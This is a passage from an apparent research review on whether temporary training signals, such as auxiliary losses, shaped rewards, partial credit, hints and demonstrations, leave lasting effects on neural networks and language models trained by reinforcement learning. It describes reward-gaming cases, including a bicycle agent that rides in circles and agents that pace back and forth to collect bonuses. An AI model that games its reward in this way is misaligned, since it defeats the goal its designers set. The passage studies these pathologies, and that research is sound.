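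The explanation has limits because an extra loss also moves the minimum, with A equal to the gradient of L_aux. Switching the loss off can therefore still send the model into a different valley. In the BERT experiments, the penalty on grammatical attention was only an extra loss, but ending it during a rapid change in the network produced a worse model.

The positional embeddings show that a component does not always have to fade either. More of the cases fit the hypothesis that a hard switch does lasting harm when the model uses the signal in its computation and the main objective alone gives little guidance for replacing it. Both conditions hold for associative recall. Only the first holds for positional embeddings, and neither holds for image generation, where the model can learn without alignment. Layer normalisation fits less well, because removing it all at once makes training break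 down numerically.

Researchers could test the hypothesis on Yang and colleagues' small transformers. They would train one group with the attention bias and another with no bias but an extra loss that rewards the attention pattern the bias produces. They would then withdraw each signal at the same step, either at once or gradually, and give every model the same further training. If the hypothesis is right, withdrawing the signal at once would do much more damage to the models trained with the bias. The researchers would also need to repeat the sudden withdrawals with a reset optimiser and a lower learning rate, to check that the damage doesn't come from the first few training steps afterwards.

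## Whether temporary rewards change what an agent ends up doing

Like an extra loss, a partial reward can be removed without immediately changing what the agent does. But an agent trained by reward collects its own training data. If the partial reward has taught it a bad habit, it may rarely try anything else once that reward is gone, and so never gather the experience that would correct the habit.

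### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest, so it could keep collecting rewards without reaching the goal.

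Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between positions costs 1, and entering the goal earns 100, so walking straight from position 1 to the goal earns 97. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for each move forward between positions. Stepping back and then forward used to lose 2 but now gains 1, so the agent can earn more by pacing back and forth than by going to the goal.

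### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. An engineer first chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, such as a higher number to states nearer the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

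Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. By the theorem, adding this extra reward doesn't change which policies are best, whatever the potential.

The reason becomes clear when we add up the extra rewards along a path from s₀ to s_T, discounting each by the time at which it arrives:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

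Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. All paths from that state gain or lose the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

In Klassen's example, we can give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, give the goal a potential of 0, and set γ to 1. A move forward then earns an extra 3, a move back loses 3, and entering the goal loses 9.

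| Path from position 1 | Original reward | With a bonus of 3 per forward move | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Twenty steps back on the way | 57 | 126 | 57 |

From position 3, which has a potential of 6, every total would be 6 lower than in the original task, so the straight path would still be best.

Shaping subtracts 9 when the agent reaches the goal because, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, the guarantee requires zero potential at every state where an attempt can end. Suppose the goal gave a reward of only 1, and the agent could also give up at position 1 for a reward of 0. Giving up would be best, because walking to the goal would give a return of −2. If the goal kept a potential of 9, walking there would return 7 and become the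 best policy.

Conversely, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that lacks this form may make a worse policy look best. Many rewards in use lack it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) discusses rewards that language models write for other agents. These rewards can include penalties for standing still. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone prevents endless pacing but can still change which route is best. A bonus at every step can favour longer attempts.

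A potential-based reward does not need to be withdrawn to restore the original task, because it never changed which policy is best. It can also fade out during training, since the theorem's guarantee still holds when the potential changes. The added rewards cancel as long as the potential added on entering a state equals the potential subtracted on leaving it. Withdrawing any other added reward restores the original objective, but the agent keeps the behavior it learned until further training changes it.

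### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem covers how policies rank, but not which one a finite run of training will reach. Many agents learn Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward for taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with Q-values based on the potential. The added reward therefore works like a different starting point, and its influence may still show if a run ends early.

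Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the highest total the agent can earn from each state. In the example, this gives potentials of 97, 98, 99 and 100. Every move forward then earns 0 and every move back loses 2, so the agent can identify the best move without looking ahead. But an engineer who knew these potentials would already have solved the task.

A bad potential has the opposite effect. With potentials of 9, 6, 3 and 0, each move towards the goal loses 4 and each move away gains 2. Walking straight to the goal is still the best policy, with a total of 88, but the agent has no evidence of this until it first reaches the goal. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a poor potential can slow learning and waste exploration without changing the best policy. If training stops too soon, the agent may never discover that policy.

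### When every attempt fails

When a checker marks only a language model's final answers, each attempt earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A common method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The model's parameters then move in the direction Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ), where π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to attempt yᵢ. Attempts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The table shows some groups of four.

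| Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model succeeds on average once in 200 attempts, only about 8% of groups of 16 contain a success. The third row adds partial credit, for instance when one program passes three of ten tests and another passes one. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, passing three tests in the third row has almost as large an advantage as complete success in the second.

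A potential-based reward would not help if GRPO used only each attempt's total reward. All the attempts start from the same prompt, so the potential would add the same amount to each, and subtracting the mean would remove it. To break the tie, partial credit has to rank complete attempts differently from the pass/fail reward, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how rare success can be before training fails. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. They also tried partial credit, giving more reward to outputs that needed fewer edits to match the quotation and, on one competition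 mathematics problem, rewarding correct intermediate steps. They conclude that a detailed and accurate reward can teach a model to do something it almost never did before. But they built each reward from the known answer to a single task, so these results provide little evidence about learning a general skill.

### Partial credit as a warm-up

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested partial credit on a family of programming problems. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the main family, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. They invented both the programming notation and the problems, so the model could not have seen either before.

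The training set had 742 problems and the test set had 100. The model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, solved none of the problems even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass/fail reward made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

The researchers then switched from partial credit to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100%, including on the test problems.

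Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts. At the end of the warm-up, the model was therefore producing fewer than one fully correct program every 13 steps. A test when the partial credit was withdrawn would have found almost no benefit, but the partial credit had apparently brought the model close enough to solving the problems for rare successes to start the learning.

This is strong evidence that the warm-up had a useful lasting effect, since the model made no progress without it and performed almost perfectly with it. It does not show that the model could never have learned without the warm-up. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has about a 28% chance of failing all 12,800 attempts if it tries each of 100 problems 128 times. As with the plateaus in parity learning, the warm-up may have shortened a very long search. Sun and colleagues also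 used the same random seed throughout, so the length of the plateau could differ with other seeds.

Partial credit also helped when the model succeeded only rarely. On another Manufactoria family, a 100-step warm-up with partial credit led to faster and steadier learning than pass/fail training from the start. But on a harder family, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never solved a problem.

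Partial credit is easy to give for programs because they can pass some tests and fail others. *ExpRL* (2026) describes a similar first stage for question-and-answer problems, in which the model assigns credit to each of its own attempts by comparing it with a reference solution.

### Easier problems instead of partial credit

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Their task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph from the centre to a named endpoint. The hard version had ten branches of ten nodes each, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved it. They excluded supervised demonstrations before reinforcement learning because they wanted to compare methods meant to work without any initial success.

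Two of these methods give credit to individual reasoning steps. They estimate the chance of success before and after each step by having a model finish the solution several times from each point. A step earns credit if it raises that chance. If every attempt fails, both estimates are zero and the step gets no credit. The methods failed even when training lasted about five times as long as ordinary training.

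Prakash and Buvanesh then used a more capable model to finish the solutions. It solved about 85% of the hard problems, and about 60% of the steps now earned nonzero credit. The model in training still failed, and often ended up repeating characters or words. The researchers suspect that the two models were too different, so a step that helped the capable model did not necessarily help the one in training.

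The model did learn the hard task when half of its training problems were easier ones with five branches of five nodes. It used only a pass/fail reward. The kind of easy problem mattered:

- With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering, which was not enough for the hard graphs.
- With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack.
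- With a mixture of all three easy kinds and the hard one, it learned the hard task, so the researchers did not have to know in advance which easy problems would help.

Sun and colleagues also found that difficulty alone is a poor guide to choosing intermediate problems. They trained a model on basic Manufactoria problems, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the main family, which involves patterns of colours. The model succeeded on the main family after practising with patterns of colours, but not after practising with tapes that represented numbers.

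The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues' tests measure how much of the task a failed program gets right. The step-by-step methods measure the chance of complete success, so they provide no signal when the model always fails. Prakash and Buvanesh did not try a direct equivalent of Sun and colleagues' tests, such as credit for each correct node on the path.

The easy problems also stayed in the mixture throughout training. A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard graphs. Engineers could probably have removed the easy problems at that point, because the hard ones would have given the model plenty of successes to learn from.

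Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that a mixture of short and long problems can work without a schedule when a model learns from examples. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for a simplified transformer rewarded only for its final answer. Progress is steady if each length in the mixture is a modest multiple of the one before, but larger gaps lead to long plateaus and sudden jumps. They saw a similar pattern when training on multiplication problems with different numbers of digits.

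### Partial credit when the model already succeeds

Most training sets contain many problems that the model can already solve sometimes. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared partial credit with pass/fail rewards in this more common setting. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps and tested them on 403 others. The table shows pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. RLOO is similar to GRPO but does not divide by the spread of the rewards.

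| Model and method | Pass@1, pass/fail reward | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, pass/fail reward | Pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

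In the first comparison, partial credit sped up early learning and slightly raised final pass@1, but lowered pass@16 by 2 points. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, perhaps because GRPO magnifies small differences in partial credit.

The loss in pass@16 is small enough that one comparison could be misleading. In the first comparison, the model solved 15 test problems only after pass/fail training and 8 only after training with partial credit. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. But pass@16 was lower with partial credit in all four comparisons, which makes a real effect more likely.

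Partial credit can lead a model towards the wrong kind of program. Li and colleagues give the example of a brute-force solution that passes 84% of the tests but is too slow for the rest. Suppose one model always writes programs like this, while another writes a perfect program half the time and otherwise passes only 20% of the tests. Partial credit gives the first model an average of 0.84 and the second 0.6, although only the second ever solves the problem. A perfect model would score highest under either partial credit or a reward given only for passing every test, but the two rewards can rank imperfect models differently.

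To see how often this happens, the researchers studied 392 problems where every attempt in the group had failed. They used a language model to judge which failures were close to a correct solution and which took an unhelpful approach. In 57% of the groups, partial credit encouraged at least one unhelpful attempt while discouraging one that was nearly right. That share fell to as low as 22% with other judges and instructions, so the problem seems real but its frequency is uncertain.

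A better scoring rule may avoid some of the harm. *Beyond Binary* (2026) also reports that simple partial credit can lower final performance, but it describes a corrected version that raised pass@1 by up to 8.83 points with negligible extra computation.

Other forms of partial reward take a lot of computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested credit for individual reasoning steps on mathematics problems that the models could already sometimes solve. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this credit was 1.5 points ahead of one trained only on final answers. But estimating the credit used 91% of the text generated in training. When both methods generated the same amount of text, training only on final answers allowed 584 updates, compared with 50 for step credit, and finished 14.3 points ahead. With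 equal training time, it was 7.8 points ahead.

Singh and colleagues chose problems that the model had about an even chance of solving, which makes groups with both successes and failures more likely. For the same amount of generated text, this raised accuracy by 0.8 points in one model and 1.7 in another, though doubling the ordinary method's initial learning rate raised it almost as much.

### Whether the lower pass@16 is a lasting trace

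The runs in the table used partial credit until the end, so they cannot show whether its effects last after it is removed. Li and colleagues also tried temporary partial credit, training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO on partial credit for the first 256 steps and on the pass/fail reward for the remaining 512. Pass@1 was then 40.6%, the same as with pass/fail training throughout, and pass@16 was 57.8%, compared with 57.6%.

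This suggests that pass@16 was lower because the partial credit was never withdrawn. But the researchers report pass@16 only for the finished models, so it may not yet have dropped by step 256. In that case, the later training prevented the drop rather than reversing it. To test whether later training can reverse the drop, one could take a model trained with partial credit for all 768 steps, confirm that its pass@16 is lower, and continue training it with the pass/fail reward. The matched control would use the pass/fail reward throughout.

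Temporary partial credit also left no measurable benefit, unlike Sun and colleagues' warm-up. One likely reason is that the pass/fail reward already gave the model enough successes to learn from. That doesn't explain why partial credit failed to help the model solve the hardest problems. With partial credit throughout training, the model solved 45 training problems that it didn't solve with pass/fail training, but it failed on 52 that it did solve with pass/fail training. Another 774 remained unsolved either way.

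The mix of problems may matter here. Li and colleagues' model saw each training problem about 14 times, and a success on one problem might teach it little about another that needs a different algorithm. Sun and colleagues' model saw each problem about 36 times over the two stages, and all the problems required much the same method, so a rare success on one could help it solve the others. A fairer test of a temporary reward on ordinary programming problems would group the unsolved ones by the method they require and train on each group for longer.

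## Whether hints and demonstrations leave a model dependent or narrow

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, engineers can show it a solution instead of giving partial credit. They can put part of the solution in the prompt as a hint, or train the model to reproduce whole solutions, called demonstrations, before reinforcement learning begins. The model may come to depend on hints and solve only problems that someone else has started. Training on demonstrations may make it so narrow that it tries only the kind of solution it has copied, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing new to reward.

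### Demonstrations and the spread of choices

Researchers often check for narrowness by measuring a model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability across the possible next words. If those words have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Suppose only an unusual approach solves a problem, and the model chooses it over the usual one 10% of the time. The entropy of that choice is 0.33, and 57% of groups of eight attempts include the unusual approach. If its probability drops to 0.1%, the entropy is 0.008 and only 0.8% of groups include it.

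*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations with hints on 256 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed to solve in 128 attempts at each. The table shows how the model did on the same problems after training, with no hints in the prompt.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 13.6% | 32.9% |
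| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Demonstrations: full reference solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Demonstrations: reference openings that the model had completed correctly | 5.1% | 24.5% |

It is unclear whether the last two rows include any reinforcement learning. The paper introduces them as supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, but then treats reinforcement learning after demonstrations as a separate experiment.

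In that experiment, Qu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model trained on the second kind of demonstration. Its entropy had collapsed and stayed low throughout, and it solved fewer hard problems than the model trained with hints. The fairer control is reinforcement learning with no demonstrations, and the researchers describe virtually no gain over that, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the comparison with hints suggests.

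Low entropy may also be a symptom rather than the cause. When Qu and colleagues rewarded a model for higher entropy, its entropy rose out of control and it solved no more of the hard problems. Stopping the supervised training early did not help either. It left the model with high entropy and unable to write reliably in its own style or in the style of the reference solutions.

### How much demonstration is enough

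Too few demonstrations can leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reinforce. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sudoku demonstrations and saved copies after 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of the supervised steps. They then ran the same reinforcement learning from each copy. They did this for three versions of the task, in which the model saw the current board, its own past moves, or both.

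After 21% of the supervised steps, the reward stayed at zero in all three versions. After 43%, the models that could see the current board began to learn, while the model that saw only its past moves remained at zero. The amount of supervised training needed therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model. These percentages come from one training recipe and can't be used to predict how many demonstrations another task needs.

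Yuan and Xie found no harmful upper limit on Sudoku, and their other results suggest that demonstrations don't always narrow a model. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model a short course of demonstrations on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, pass@128 rose from 28% to 81% when the model could see the current board, but fell from 22% to 4% when it saw only its past moves. Both models had started with demonstrations, so the demonstrations alone don't explain why one of them became narrower.

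More demonstrations can even broaden the range of problems a model solves. After the short course, the 3-billion-parameter model that saw only its own moves solved 23% of Sudoku problems at least once in 128 attempts. After supervised training alone, which presumably lasted longer, it solved all of them.

The difference from *POPE* may come from the demonstrations. Human proofs read very differently from a language model's reasoning, whereas Sudoku moves look much the same whoever makes them. Results are also uneven for LUFFY, which mixes solutions by the language model DeepSeek-R1 into reinforcement learning. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LUFFY averaged 14.7% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 21.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 17.8% before any reinforcement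 learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 41.7% with LUFFY and 41.1% without it.

Together, the experiments show that the amount and kind of demonstrations both matter, but no single experiment has shown a model failing with too few, succeeding with more and becoming narrow with too many.

### How a hint enters and leaves the prompt

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If the prompt contains the first eight steps, the model has only two left and succeeds once in four attempts. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, the model learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. The table shows how often a group of eight attempts is mixed, first for this model and then for one that gets 80% of steps right.

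| Share of solution in the prompt | Success at 50% per step | Mixed groups | Success at 80% per step | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.8% | 11% | 60% |
| Half | 3% | 22% | 33% | 96% |
| Four fifths | 25% | 90% | 64% | 97% |
| All | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At first the model needs most of the solution to learn anything. Once it has improved, it can learn from half the solution or none. A typical method works like this:

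1. The model attempts a problem several times without a hint, and a checker marks the answers.
2. If every attempt fails, the training program adds the first part of a reference solution to the prompt and tells the model to continue from there.
3. The model makes another group of attempts. The checker marks only the final answers, and the model usually learns only from the text it wrote itself.
4. As the model improves, the program shortens the hint or stops giving it.

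Methods differ in how much of a solution they reveal at a time. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes revealing the solution in steps of 20%, and asking the model to verify it once all of it is visible. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large language model with a share of the reasoning revealed, and shrinking that share until the model works without any of it. The schedule depends on how often the model could solve each problem beforehand.

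Long hints can be counterproductive. *ADHint* (2025) reports that results were best when hints revealed at most 20% of a solution, which kept the average reward between 0.5 and 0.7. Longer hints made success too easy.

Some methods base hints directly on how well the model does without them. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hints only when a small group of unaided attempts all receive the same reward. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives no hints for the first 15% of training, because the model soon learns to solve many of the problems it fails at first. For problems the model still fails, the method offers a relevant concept, then a plan, then a concrete step, and stops at the first hint that produces a correct answer. *KnowRL* (2026) describes many other variants, including some that always reveal the same share of the solution.

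*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model as a teacher to choose how much of each solution to reveal. The teacher raised the average share from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 steps, then lowered it to 26.7% by the end. An earlier method, QuestA, revealed 50% for 100 steps and 25% afterwards. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.4% on five mathematics tests after 350 steps with AutoScaffold, compared with 61.1% after 1,100 steps with QuestA. The teacher also wrote general advice, so the faster progress may not come from better-timed hints.

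### Why practice with hints can help without them

A model trained with hints practises finishing solutions, and it is not obvious that this teaches it to start one. Qu and colleagues propose that the model learns to finish from certain promising points, so an unaided attempt only has to reach one of them. Reasoning models also tend to restate and check earlier steps, so they get some practice with the start of a problem even when a hint has covered it.

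They tested this by changing the instruction that came with the hint. The usual instruction was to study the partial solution and complete it. The new one was to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the hint. Models trained with the new instruction solved more problems with hints, but fewer without them, than models trained with the usual one.

This is the clearest evidence of dependence in these experiments because it compares the same models with and without hints. It also shows that success with hints during training can be misleading, since choosing an instruction by that score alone would have meant choosing the worse one.

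### Fading the weight of hinted attempts

Engineers can reduce how much the model learns from attempts that use a hint, instead of shortening the hint. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teach to Learn* with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When all eight unaided attempts at a problem failed, the model read a reference solution, wrote four hints for itself and made eight new attempts with each hint.

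The weight of the hinted attempts depended on two shares of the training problems: those on which every unaided attempt failed, f, and those with both successes and failures, m. The researchers smoothed these shares over time and calculated

weight = κ (f / (f + m))^γ, with a maximum of 1

Here κ sets the overall strength and γ sets how sharply the weight falls. With κ = 1 and γ = 5, the weight is 0.59 when f is nine times as large as m, but only 0.03 when they are equal. Hinted attempts therefore lose most of their influence well before the model can solve every problem.

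The table shows average accuracy without hints on nine mathematics tests. The model scored 38.02% before this training.

| Weight of hinted attempts | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|
| No hinted attempts (ordinary GRPO) | 47.58% |
| Constant | 44.96% |
| Linear decay | 48.25% |
| Exponential decay in stages | 51.25% |
| Adjusted to unaided success | 53.76% |

Keeping the weight on hints constant made the model less accurate than ordinary training did. A decline late in training is unlikely to fully explain this, because the researchers tested the version of each model that had done best on a separate set of problems without hints. The constant-weight model probably never became as good as a model trained the ordinary way. The comparison covers only accuracy without hints, and accuracy with them would be needed to tell whether the model had become dependent on hints or had simply learned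 less.

The data-driven schedule beat the better preset one by 2.5 points. The standard deviation across random seeds was at most 0.8 points in the main experiments, so the difference is probably real. However, the comparison includes only one version of each preset schedule, and a different decay rate might have done better.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared three fading speeds, set by γ, and found that γ = 5 worked best. A faster fade removed useful help early in training, while a slower one kept the model practising with hints after it could have learned more from unaided attempts. Similarly, with several hints per failed problem, accuracy rose quickly but then declined, whereas a single hint gave slower and steadier progress.

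The researchers also compared the directions of the gradients from hinted and unaided attempts during the first 50 steps. The two gradients were often nearly perpendicular, so much of the training with hints did little directly to improve unaided problem-solving.

### Measuring reliance on a hint

Xia and colleagues developed a measure of how much a correct solution depends on a hint. They take a correct solution τ that the model wrote with hint h, and compare the probability of that text with and without the hint:

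reliance = log π(τ | question and h) − log π(τ | question)

A value near zero means that the model could easily have written the same solution unaided.

If the model succeeds with probability p_h when it has the hint and p when it doesn't, the average reliance over its correct solutions is log(p_h / p) plus a term that is never negative. That term measures how much the hint changes which correct solutions the model writes. Rearranging gives

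p ≥ p_h · exp(−average reliance)

For example, if the model succeeds half the time with a hint and the average reliance is 2, it must already succeed at least 6.8% of the time without the hint. If the average reliance is 7, the minimum is only 0.05%.

The inequality describes the model at one moment and does not prove that training with the hint will improve its unaided work. It also implies that the hints that help most with a nearly impossible problem must score badly on this measure. For example, if a hint raises success from 0.1% to 50%, the average reliance must be at least log 500, or about 6.2.

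Xia and colleagues used the measure to train a second model that writes hints, rewarding it for hints that produce mixed groups and penalizing it for reliance. In practice they divide the reliance by the length of the solution, so the guarantee no longer applies directly. Reliance stayed low during training with the penalty but rose steadily without it. Adding the penalty raised the Llama model's average accuracy without hints from 23.7% to 24.6%, and the Qwen2.5 model's from 42.7% to 44.2%.

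The penalty also changed the hints. For a problem about two moving lines, the hint writer trained without the penalty wrote a 108-word hint that set up most of the algebra, and the model then succeeded 38% of the time. The hint writer trained with the penalty only suggested, in 18 words, introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and the model succeeded 13% of the time.

A short hint can still reveal too much of the answer. In another problem, the model must find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25. The hint with the penalty was to expect "a result just above 25". A measure based on the probability of the model's text does not reliably detect a leaked answer.

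### Checking the help on held-out tasks

In *AutoScaffold*, the teacher model tests its general advice before using it. Every ten training steps, it reads some of the student model's attempts and proposes advice for each type of task. The student then tries a set of tasks held out from training, once with no advice, once with the current advice and once with the proposed advice. The teacher uses the three success rates to decide whether to adopt the new advice, keep the old, combine the two or remove the advice. It does not test partial solutions in this way.

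At least half of the training groups get no advice, so the student keeps practising without help. The teacher is instructed to start withdrawing advice once the student succeeds more than half the time on its own.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested variations of the method on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter student. They measured all the scores without advice.

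| Training | Success without advice |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without advice | 86.7% |
| Full method | 93.9% |
| Advice in every training group | 86.0% |
| No testing on held-out tasks | 79.8% |
| Fixed advice from an earlier project | 78.6% |

On this task, constant advice cancelled the benefit, leaving the student about as good as one that had never received any. Untested and outdated advice did much more damage.

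### What accuracy without hints leaves out

Most of these methods pass a basic test for dependence. In the next table, every model solves the problems without hints, and those trained with hints do better than those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Each paper uses a different set of mathematics problems, so scores are not comparable between papers.

| Source | Model | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
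|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Xia and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.1% | 44.2% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | 47.6% | 53.8% |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Nemotron, 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 45.2% | 50.9% |

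The gains are not always reproducible. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that Scaf-GRPO raised the average score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 26.1% to 28.8%. Xia and colleagues cite results from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, which used different training problems and a slightly different set of tests. In those results, the same model scored 21.5% with Scaf-GRPO and 21.9% with ordinary GRPO.

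Hints also take extra computing time. Each training step in Xia and colleagues' method took 3.8 times as long as an ordinary step for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen2.5 model. Some of the advantage might disappear if ordinary training had the same computing time.

Many of the methods also keep giving hints until training ends. Qu and colleagues included a fixed-length hint in half of their hard prompts throughout training, and AutoScaffold still revealed about a quarter of each solution at the end. Testing these models without hints shows that they can work alone, but not how much of the benefit would last if training continued without hints.

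The evidence on narrowness is thinner. Hints raised pass@16 by almost ten points on Qu and colleagues' hard problems, and from 81.4% to 82.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The model trained with hints therefore solved a wider range of problems, but pass@16 doesn't measure how many methods the model can use to solve each one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also narrow a model, by concentrating on problems the model can already solve. When Qu and colleagues added about 1,000 easier problems to the hard ones, pass@1 on the hard problems was 2.2%, compared with 14.0% when they also included hints. The easier problems left less of the training for the hard ones, which may explain part of the drop. In the graph experiments described earlier, easier problems made the hard task learnable, but those problems were smaller versions of the same task.

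One example suggests that a hint can influence how a model approaches a problem after the hint is removed. Qu and colleagues gave a model the start of a solution that tried to maximize a sum by constructing extreme cases. After training, the model also explored extreme cases without the hint. The model trained not to repeat its hints took a different approach. Learning the hint's approach is useful if that approach works, but it could also make the model less likely to try other methods. These papers evaluate their finished models almost entirely on accuracy, which cannot show whether the models try fewer methods.

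## Whether the trace shrinks with model size and further training

Most of the lasting traces described so far were found in small networks or fairly short runs. They would matter less if they faded in larger models or over longer training. Two older findings suggest that more training of the same kind often does not remove them, but researchers have since found ways to repair the trace in both cases.

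### Starting from half the data

When new data arrives, warm-starting from an existing model seems to take less computation than training a new one. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on a random half of the data until they stopped improving, then on all of it, and compared them with networks trained on all the data from random weights. On new images from CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network scored 74.4% with the warm start and 78.0% without it. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. On photographs of house numbers, they were almost the same. The warm-started networks fitted their training images just as well as the others.

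The first half of the data was representative of the whole dataset, unlike blurred photographs, yet training on it for a few epochs was enough to lower final accuracy. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, was barely affected.

Some combinations of batch size and learning rate closed the gap between warm-started and fresh networks. The warm-started networks then took as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights correlated little with their starting weights, so they had apparently recovered by losing what they had learned in the first stage. A penalty on large weights narrowed the gap but didn't close it. These networks trained without augmentation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, augmentation removed much of the damage from random labels, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary practice.

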